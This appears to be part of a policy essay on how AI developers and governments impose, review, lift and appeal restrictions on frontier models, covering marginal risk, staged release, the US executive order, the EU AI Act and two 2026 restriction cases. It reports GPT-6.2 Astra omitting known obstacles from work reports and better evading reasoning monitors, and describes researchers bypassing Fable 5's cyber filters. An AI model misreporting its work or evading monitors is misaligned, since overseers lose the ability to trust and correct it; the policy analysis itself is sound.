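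Instead of returning to that model, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A replacement's own results have to justify its release, and these were mixed. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This is similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

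A comparison with GPT-6 Astra also doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than the model OpenAI rejected. Jain's description of the bar is too general for an outsider to apply. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, so its good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence than the same behaviour from its predecessor.

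OpenAI's decision may still have been right, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and a successor that behaves about as well adds little risk from misbehaviour. But a developer that compares each model only with the last could accept many small declines that add up to a large one. It should keep an older model, or a fixed set of scores, as a second point of comparison.

### Did OpenAI put GPT-6 Cyber's abilities on general sale?

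OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, a limit the trade publication PYMNTS reported at the time. After GPT-6.2 came out twelve days later, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had begun selling models with comparable capabilities to the public, and that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as the banks' defenders.

The claim about capability is plausible. In the system card, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models as Critical in cyber and called them the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity tasks. Infobae reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. However, thezvi notes that Irregular's outside tests found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6 Cyber beats on most cyber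 tasks. These results don't settle whether the public models match GPT-6 Cyber.

Buying the model doesn't give a customer free use of its cyber abilities, so the conclusion about attackers doesn't follow. OpenAI tightened the default limits on higher-risk requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, it planned to offer reduced refusals at launch only to a smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red, the access tier for the most advanced defensive work and for offensive tasks. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that when AISI published its results on Zero Energy, OpenAI pointed out that the public version had stricter limits and that access to cyber functions required separate vetting. Attackers have the same tools as defenders only if they can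 defeat those limits.

OpenAI justified the release by citing its safeguards, which it described as its strongest yet. These are meant to stop both malicious users and models that take unauthorised actions during legitimate work. The company did not claim that the abilities had become harmless or that rivals had made them widely available.

The release tightened the restriction for many defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that the new limits would obstruct some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the GPT-6.2 models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work. Customers who upgraded got a more capable model that would do less of this work. A restriction can become stricter from one version to the next without anyone announcing that it has returned, so a developer should publish what each user group can do before and after a release.

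### When a rival's model is the reason

The availability of comparable models differs in kind from the other three grounds. It lowers the marginal risk because attackers can now do much of the damage with those models, but it does not make the restricted model safer, its safeguards stronger or potential targets harder to attack.

Let $H_1$ be the harm to expect if the developer releases a dangerous model and $H_0$ the harm if it does not. The marginal risk is

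$$M = H_1 - H_0.$$

In the earlier invented example, a dangerous model would lead to 21 attacks a year, and there would be none without it, so $M$ was 21. Suppose a rival publishes a model that criminals use for 18 attacks a year, and releasing the restricted model as well would bring the total to 22. $M$ falls to 4, even though the public is much worse off than before. If a closed launch still harms honest users as much as one attack would, it is now worthwhile only if the model is more than 25% likely to be dangerous. At a probability of 29.6%, the developer should keep the restriction, though the case for it is now much weaker.

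Who can use the rival's model matters as much as how good it is. Commey estimates what release would add for each group. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate $\lambda$, and the restricted model offers that group a capability worth $q$, release at time $t$ adds an expected $q e^{-\lambda t}$, where $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the probability that the group still has no substitute. The rates below are Commey's illustrative baseline values.

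| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Share of the capability that release adds after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | They rarely look for one | Nearly all | Nearly all |

On these figures, release helps opportunistic attackers most, defenders less, and sophisticated attackers least. To justify a general release, a developer would have to argue that opportunistic attackers already have something similar, or that the gain to defenders outweighs the damage those attackers would do. It isn't enough to point out that foreign intelligence services already have something similar.

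Commey also notes that one model may replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion. The developer could then lift its limit on finding flaws and keep the limit on attacks.

The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers argue the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for defenders, already put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This is a good reason to give verified defenders more permissive tools, but a weaker reason to give everyone the same tools, since an attacker with an open-weight model may still find the restricted model considerably better.

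A developer that eases a restriction because a rival hosts a substitute model should make the easing temporary and check the rival's access rules at each review. The rival can withdraw the model or improve its filters, and the restriction would then be useful again.

### Competition clauses and the ratchet

Some company policies contain a general form of this argument, such as OpenAI's clause on rivals' less protected models. The Meta policy that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes bases its threshold on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a rival's release can move a Meta model below the threshold without any decision to relax the rules. OpenAI's approach is better here because it requires the company to announce the change.

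In December 2025, eight of the twelve company policies METR compared, including Anthropic's, had conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were not ready. Under its new policy, the decision to delay a dangerous model depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable systems.

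Critics reply that each release then justifies the next. If every developer may add up to 10% to the risk that other companies' models already pose, and each adds the full 10%, the risk after ten releases is 2.6 times what it was, though each developer can truthfully say it added only a little. Developers rarely have to wait long for a release to cite. In the week that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of general ability, and GPT-6.2 came out less than two weeks later.

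OpenAI's clause partly addresses this by requiring the company to remain more protective than the developer it cites. But the least careful developer with a comparable model still determines how far everyone else may ease their restrictions, and the clause cannot make that developer improve.

Anthropic's condition is more open to the criticism because it depends on what rivals will soon have as well as what they have released. Two companies could each expect the other to go ahead, and both build a model that neither would have built first. Anthropic could correctly answer that if it paused until a rival's release was certain, it would already have lost the lead it needed. But under this condition, the company forecasts its rivals' progress just when it has most to gain from overestimating it.

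If a company reported every easing against both the current market and a fixed year, governments could see how much risk a series of individually defensible decisions had added. OpenAI's High threshold for biology already uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. The comparison wouldn't settle whether the company should ease a restriction, since holding back its own model can't undo a rival's release, but a rule that bound all developers could then limit the total risk.

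### The end of the clozapine programme

Clozapine helps some people with schizophrenia for whom other drugs have failed, but it can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. For more than thirty years, American rules made supply of the drug conditional on blood tests. Under the latest safety programme, which the FDA approved in 2015, doctors and pharmacies had to be certified, and doctors had to report patients' test results to a central system.

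The programme also kept the drug from people who needed it. A missing form or a fault in the system could interrupt treatment, and stopping clozapine suddenly can bring back psychosis. After problems with a new version of the system in November 2021, the FDA temporarily allowed pharmacists to dispense the drug without the system's authorisation. Officials therefore had about three years' experience of a looser rule before they had to decide whether to end the programme.

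In November 2024, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the reporting requirement was no longer necessary. The FDA announced in February 2025 that it no longer expected doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part, and formally removed the programme in June. It kept the warning about neutropenia on clozapine's label and still recommended regular blood tests, but concluded that doctors could manage the risk without a central programme.

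The clozapine case is closest to lifting a restriction because other safeguards suffice. An AI developer could do as the FDA did and keep monitoring but stop making access depend on it, for instance by ending its approval of individual customers while continuing to monitor their use. But three years without incident under a loose rule would be less reassuring for an AI model than for clozapine, because attackers look for ways round a safeguard. A mistake could also harm people who never agreed to the model's release, such as the victims of a cyberattack, whereas a patient can weigh the danger of clozapine against the benefit.

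### Lifting in stages and going back

OpenAI widens access to its cyber models one generation at a time. On the day it gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers, and it planned to extend the new model to them over the coming weeks. This gives the company experience with an older model before it takes the same step with a stronger one. But "the coming weeks" is a timetable, and a staged release needs conditions as well. The invented company could use these:

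| Stage | Who has access | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 vetted security firms | Outside testers fail for two weeks to get past the public filter; the filter stops fewer than 2% of the firms' ordinary requests |
| 2 | 2,000 existing business customers, with the filter on | 100,000 sessions over at least 30 days with no detected breach; monitoring staff stop nine in ten planted attacks within 30 minutes |
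| 3 | The public, with the filter and identity checks | 90 days without a repeatable way past the filter; a new outside test |
| 4 | The public, with the filter alone | None; the company repeats the outside test for each new version |

The numbers in the second stage allow a rough calculation. If the monitors catch 90% of breaches and find none in 100,000 sessions, the upper bound on the breach rate is

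$$\frac{3}{0.9 \times 100{,}000} \approx 0.0033\%.$$

In 10 million public sessions, that allows about 333 breaches. The real number could be higher, since existing business customers are unlikely to include many criminals. The second stage can still reliably show how often the filter obstructs honest work and whether the model exceeds its instructions. The third stage is the first real test against attackers, so the company should have its monitoring staff at full strength on the day it starts.

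A new product built on the same model should go through the stages separately. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. A fault in an always-on agent can do damage for longer, so results from ordinary conversations are not enough to clear it.

The company also needs to decide in advance what would make it return to the previous stage. If someone finds a repeatable way past the filter, the company should go back immediately, before it knows how many people used it. It would then have 14 days to repair the filter, test the repair and either resume the stage or impose a new restriction with its own term. This provisional return can rest on weaker evidence than the original restriction did, because a false alarm restricts honest users for only two weeks.

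The company should be slower to react to routine test scores, because they vary by chance. Suppose it makes 300 attempts on the filter every week, and the true breach rate is a tolerable 1%. If it reimposed the restriction whenever the measured rate rose above 1%, chance alone would trigger the restriction in about 35% of weeks. With a limit of 3%, that would happen in about one week in a thousand. The company should therefore lift the restriction at one rate and reimpose it at a higher one, so that customers don't gain and lose access to the model every few weeks.

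To reimpose a restriction, the company returns to the last stage that worked. If the identity checks fail but the filter still works, it can suspend new accounts and let existing customers keep their access. If someone gets past the filter, it can send cyber requests to an older model while it repairs the filter. It should tell customers that it may do this when it lifts the restriction, because a hospital that has built its security checks around the model will need a substitute the same day it loses access.

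## Deciding who imposes, reviews and hears appeals

The hypothetical company wrote its own trigger, appointed both test teams, chose the restriction and will decide whether to renew it. If a hospital's software supplier thinks it should have been among the 50 vetted firms, it can complain only to the people who left it out. A government that restricts a model can easily end up with the same powers.

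Human rights law treats an unfair procedure as a fault even when the decision was correct. In 1979, the European Court of Human Rights found that the detention of the Dutch patient Frits Winterwerp was justified. But it also held that the Dutch courts had violated his right to have a court review his detention, because they kept renewing it without hearing him. A company can't claim the protection the law gives a detained person, but a hearing is still useful because the affected party often knows something the decision-maker doesn't.

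### Five roles

A restriction involves five jobs, and combining the job of deciding with any of the others creates a particular risk.

| Role | Task | Risk if the decision-maker also does it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Write the trigger | The wording changes once the results are in |
| Testing | Produce the finding | Testing stops when the result is convenient |
| Deciding | Impose, ease or lift the restriction | – |
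| Reviewing | Check at set dates whether the grounds still hold | The reviewer defends the first decision, or forgets it |
| Hearing appeals | Rule on complaints that a decision was wrong or unfair | People must persuade the very officials they are complaining about |

Anthropic twice clarified its threshold for AI research, each time making it harder to reach. Both times, it set the standard and also decided whether its own models met it. It may have had good reasons for the changes, but those reasons would have been easier to believe if they had come from a body with no model to release.

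Hiring outside testers only partly solves this problem. Safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A developer can also limit an evaluator's access or stop using its services, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out. This gives an evaluator that wants another contract a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

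Officials who expect the public to blame them for an attack may be tempted to lower a threshold until a model they already distrust crosses it. They may also be tempted to go easy on an industry they are supposed to promote. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a new agency.

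Separating roles takes time and money, however, and one body can hold two roles fairly safely if outsiders can check its work. The Associated Press gives the example of the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. Because the data are public, a biased test would be hard to hide. In an emergency, one official may have to restrict a model within an hour. The most important separation is then between that official and the people who later review the decision.

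### Executive Order 14409

The US government gives a central role in its arrangement for advanced models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. An order printed in the Federal Register directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials.

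Read literally, those words concern the threshold. The order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model has reached it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as having the director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. The process covers only cyber, and the order creates no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons.

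The designation has little legal force. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It also creates no right enforceable against the government in court. A developer that disagrees with a designation can decline to take part, but the order gives it no way to appeal.

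David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, defended this design as narrow and quick. In a post quoted by Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he wrote that the framework was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". He added that shortening the review from the 90 days in an earlier draft would let developers take part without delaying releases. These are advantages over requiring a licence for every model, but the limit to step-changes comes from Sacks's post, and the order leaves the threshold to a classified process.

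Officials finished the framework by their August deadline. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would learn the details. The framework was still not public on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

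Secrecy about the rules also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big companies had read the framework, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company can't prepare for a test it knows about only from the news. The framework also doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, an AI policy consultant, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The government's review can therefore delay an American model without affecting a foreign substitute that attackers could download.

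### Whether "voluntary" is accurate

Critics and defenders disagree most about whether a developer can really refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that developers can't. It says the export-control order against Anthropic in June showed every other developer what might happen if it refused, and that President Trump had taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that an administration could use the same unreviewed power to reward allies and punish enemies.

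Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm alert, reaches a similar but milder conclusion. The order creates review periods, a class of trusted partners and a body for sharing software flaws, and companies could come to treat these as requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage.

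Both outcomes could happen together. A developer on good terms with officials might skip a review without consequences, while one in a dispute with them would take a serious risk by doing so. This is worse than either a voluntary scheme or an openly compulsory one, because the obligation then depends on politics. The text of the order supports its defenders, but the events of June make the critics' account of how it works in practice plausible.

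Developers have the weakest grounds for appeal against export controls, where the government's power is strongest. The main US export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the law that courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies. A developer can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or exceeds the government's authority, but it can't make the usual argument that the agency ignored evidence or gave poor reasons.

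### What secrecy protects

The government has good reason to keep its tests secret. If the tasks became public, a developer could train a model to fail them, or another model could pass using leaked answers. A detailed cyber test might also show foreign attackers which systems the government worries about. Developers, for their part, won't share unreleased models without protection for their trade secrets. The order requires such protection and precautions against dishonest insiders.

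These reasons apply to test questions, raw results and technical details of models, but not to a general description of the threshold, the standard of proof, the name of the person who decides, the deadlines or the rules for choosing partners. Medical licensing boards keep their exam questions secret but tell candidates what the exam covers and how to challenge a result. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* draws a comparison with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can later examine.

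OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their general thresholds. A government that did the same might show developers how to stay just below its threshold, but a developer that tries to do so by making its model less able to carry out attacks is doing roughly what the government wants. The concern is stronger for exact pass marks, which officials could keep secret along with the test questions.

Secrecy can also create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target if they are used to collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats. Whoever runs the review should collect only what the test requires and delete what it no longer needs.

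### Independent assessors

A plan published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, would keep the benchmark classified but take the testing away from the agency that decides. Its author, Mingyan Liu, would give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that do research for government sponsors under contracts that restrict outside work. Several already do classified cyber research, and AI developers don't fund them.

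The fuller version, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, has five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs.
4. It reports that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined", and describes its methods and their limits.
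5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

The plan is modeled on the way US agencies approve cloud computing services, where independent assessors test each service but an official decides whether to accept the risk. The federation suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the plan's first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, though it says a firm figure would need a formal estimate.

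Separate testers could notice a faulty test, and their written report would make it harder for the director to designate a model for reasons unrelated to the result. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would also fund the assessors, so they would be independent of developers but not of the department that decides. The director should therefore have to explain in writing any departure from the assessors' verdict, and a reviewer outside the department should be able to read both the explanation and the assessors' report.

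The "undetermined" verdict is useful because an assessor doesn't have to present a doubtful result as a clear one. But it leaves the director to decide how to act on "cannot rule out", and the director could treat the verdict as a reason for caution or as clearance. The benchmarks should specify how to treat it before anyone tests a model. The five steps end with the director's decision, so a developer would still need somewhere to appeal.

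### The US testing centre

The Commerce Department already has a civilian body that could do some of this work, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the centre's 2025 mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The mandate also includes guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad, so the centre has some of the same conflict the Atomic Energy Commission had between testing an industry and promoting it.

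As a civilian agency, the centre could share its findings with the public. In June 2026, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told it to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving the centre's power. A developer might welcome a technically competent tester because officials who don't understand the model could otherwise delay its launch.

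The Associated Press described a weak institution in November. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted just days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. If one full test used $400,000 of computing, the maximum for the invented company, the centre's whole budget would pay for 25 tests and leave nothing for staff.

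Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

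Closeness could help get decisions made, since a finding that no senior official reads won't stop a dangerous launch. But it could also compromise the testing, because staff who depend on an office for support may hesitate to send it unwelcome results. The centre could get some of the benefit at less risk if it had to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date and only its own director could change the findings. Some of the centre's work is still public. FedScoop reported in October that its partnership with Scale had produced a first benchmark, DualChem. A benchmark helps others test models, but it doesn't replace the centre's own published verdict on a particular model.

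Trump has asked companies to police themselves. Officials met the signatories of his voluntary AI accord on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The committee would add a reviewer inside each company, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and customers and competitors have no one to appeal to under the accord.

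### Selecting trusted partners

Whoever selects a model's trusted partners decides which organisations gain a commercial advantage by using it before their competitors. Every extra user also increases the risk of a leak. Under the order, developers and officials choose partners together, with no public criteria. In August it was unclear whether any foreign governments would qualify.

People with quite different politics worry that officials could abuse the arrangement for political ends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that it could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly approving one political party's national committee as a partner before an election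 and refusing the other. No one has reported such abuse, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it without published criteria.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent, seek public comment and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The Federation cites a government partnership on cyber defence that began in 2021 without clear membership rules. Large companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, dominated the partnership's first group, and the responsible agency's advisers later urged it to explain how others could join.

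For a model that finds software flaws, the criteria might include how many people depend on the applicant's software, how quickly the applicant can install fixes, and whether it can protect the model and keep records of its use. These criteria would favour a small company whose program runs in 500 hospitals over a large one with nothing critical to defend. If more applicants qualify than the developer can safely admit, the developer could rank them by the number of people their systems protect and publish the ranking rule.

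A developer should be free to reject an applicant that meets the criteria if it has specific evidence of danger, such as a stolen account. But it should record the reason, and any complaint should be heard by someone other than the person who rejected the applicant. The developer shouldn't consider price when choosing partners, because that can turn a safety measure into an exclusive product.

### What the European Commission can order

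Articles 92 to 94 of the EU's AI Act give the European Commission a much stronger power over general-purpose models and set out the procedure for using it. The Commission has been able to enforce these articles since August 2026.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from an independent scientific panel. It may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline.

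Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are called requests, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action.

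Article 93 oddly sets a clearer standard of proof for requesting measures to reduce a risk than for restricting or withdrawing a model, which is more severe. Before the Commission requests risk-reduction measures, its evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't repeat this condition for a restriction or withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", like the other measures. But the EU's general principle of proportionality still applies, so the Commission would probably have to justify a withdrawal at least as carefully.

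Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that EU law gives sellers of other products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. A provider can also ask the EU's courts to annul the decision.

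This divides roles better than the US order does, because outside experts can do the testing and judges hear the appeal. But the articles set no end date for a restriction and no schedule for reviewing one, and they give procedural rights only to the provider. A hospital that depends on a withdrawn model gets no hearing under Article 94. To sue, it would have to convince a court that the decision concerned it directly and individually, which is difficult.

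### State laws and federal proposals

American states have mostly required developers to disclose what they are doing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework. The law has no procedure for approving a model before release.

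New York came closer to gaining the power to block releases. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits of large frontier developers. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits a particular use of AI by barring companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional.

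Reporting and audit duties can still lead to a restriction. An audit might reveal that a company had released a model without the safeguards it promised in its framework, and the company might withdraw the model to avoid a penalty or a lawsuit. But the company would make that decision, so its customers would have only their contracts to rely on. A state that wanted the power to stop a launch would need to add a standard of proof, a time limit and an appeal.

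Congress has only proposals so far. MeriTalk reported that Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would have federal scientists write safety standards for models capable of catastrophic harm and require independent audits before release. Its process for challenging decisions applies to those influenced by AI, in areas such as employment and credit, not to restrictions on AI itself. The Congressional Research Service also mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

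The Center for American Progress cites two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address dangerous models and government power over them. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. Judicial review is more useful to a small developer than a congressional vote, because the developer can show a judge that the evidence is weak but is unlikely to win a majority in Congress.

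### What an affected developer or user should receive

An affected party could judge and contest a restriction if it had the reasons, the evidence, a review date and a way to challenge the decision. A developer under a government order has more at stake than one customer of a restricted model, and needs more in each of these respects.

| | Developer restricted by a government | User or applicant refused by a developer |
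|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The trigger, the finding, and why a milder measure would not do | The rule or criterion that led to the refusal |
| Evidence | The test report and logs, with secret parts open to a cleared expert | The facts about the applicant that the developer relied on, unless they would help an attacker |
| Review date | The date on which the restriction ends or officials must justify it again | The date of the next review, or when the applicant can try again |
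| Challenge | A hearing within ten working days before people who did not decide, then a court | Reconsideration by a different member of staff, then an outside body if the loss is serious |

Secret evidence makes the developer's hearing difficult but not impossible. In British national security cases, a lawyer with security clearance can examine secret material on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that a detained person must know enough about the allegations to give that lawyer effective instructions. An AI developer is better placed than a detainee because it has the model and can repeat a test from a general description. Officials could disclose that the model broke into hardened servers without naming the software, and let an expert with security clearance replay the logs.

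The government should also have to prove its case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court considered a law that required a censor's approval before anyone could show a film. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and, within a short fixed period, either approve the film or go to court, where a judge must decide promptly. US courts have not settled how far this protection for speech extends to AI models. But the procedure is a workable design for restrictions based on uncertain evidence, because the official can act before the proof is complete and the developer doesn't have to disprove an open-ended suspicion.

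A challenge has to be decided before the restriction ends. If a developer wins a hearing 14 days into a 90-day restriction, it can sell the model for the remaining 76 days. If it has to wait a year for a court ruling, the restriction will already have ended, and the ruling will help only with later models. The quick hearing should therefore cover the evidence and the choice of measure, and leave disputed points of law to the court. Filing a challenge shouldn't automatically suspend the restriction, because a developer could then release a dangerous model just by filing one.

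Users need a simpler procedure because there are far more of them. Filters like those on Claude Fable 5 may act in several sessions out of a hundred, too many for a company to hold a hearing over every blocked request. It can log complaints about individual requests and use them to measure the filter's false alarms. People whose accounts are closed or whose applications are rejected deserve an individual answer. EU law already requires large online platforms to explain why they suspend an account and to have qualified staff supervise complaint handling, rather than leaving it entirely to software.

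The hospital's software supplier might then learn that the company had rejected it for having no secure place to store the model's results. The supplier could tell the company if that was wrong, or fix the problem and reapply before the 90-day review.

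## Two restrictions followed from start to end

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their newest models, Anthropic under a binding US government order and OpenAI at the government's request. Neither restriction had a published trigger, an end date or stated conditions for lifting it, yet both ended within three weeks.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. Mythos 5 is the same model without the cyber filters. Amazon's researchers then found a way past Fable's filters and used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

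At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, or face criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

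The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. But US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a *deemed export*), so the ban also covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the models were offline by 10pm.

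Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department's export bureau had concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls his choice of that rule odd. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

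On 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed the order in a second letter, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The exemption included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable, so for the next four days Anthropic could restore Mythos 5, which had no cyber filters, but not Fable, which had them.

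He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Cyprus Mail reported in July that Mythos 5 was still available only to some US organisations.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, the White House adviser, gave the fullest on-the-record account of the government's case. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then issued the order reluctantly, and he denied any link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

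Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but disputed its importance. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government. Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that Fable had also produced the exploit code, which the first statement had not mentioned. But all eight other models it tried, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

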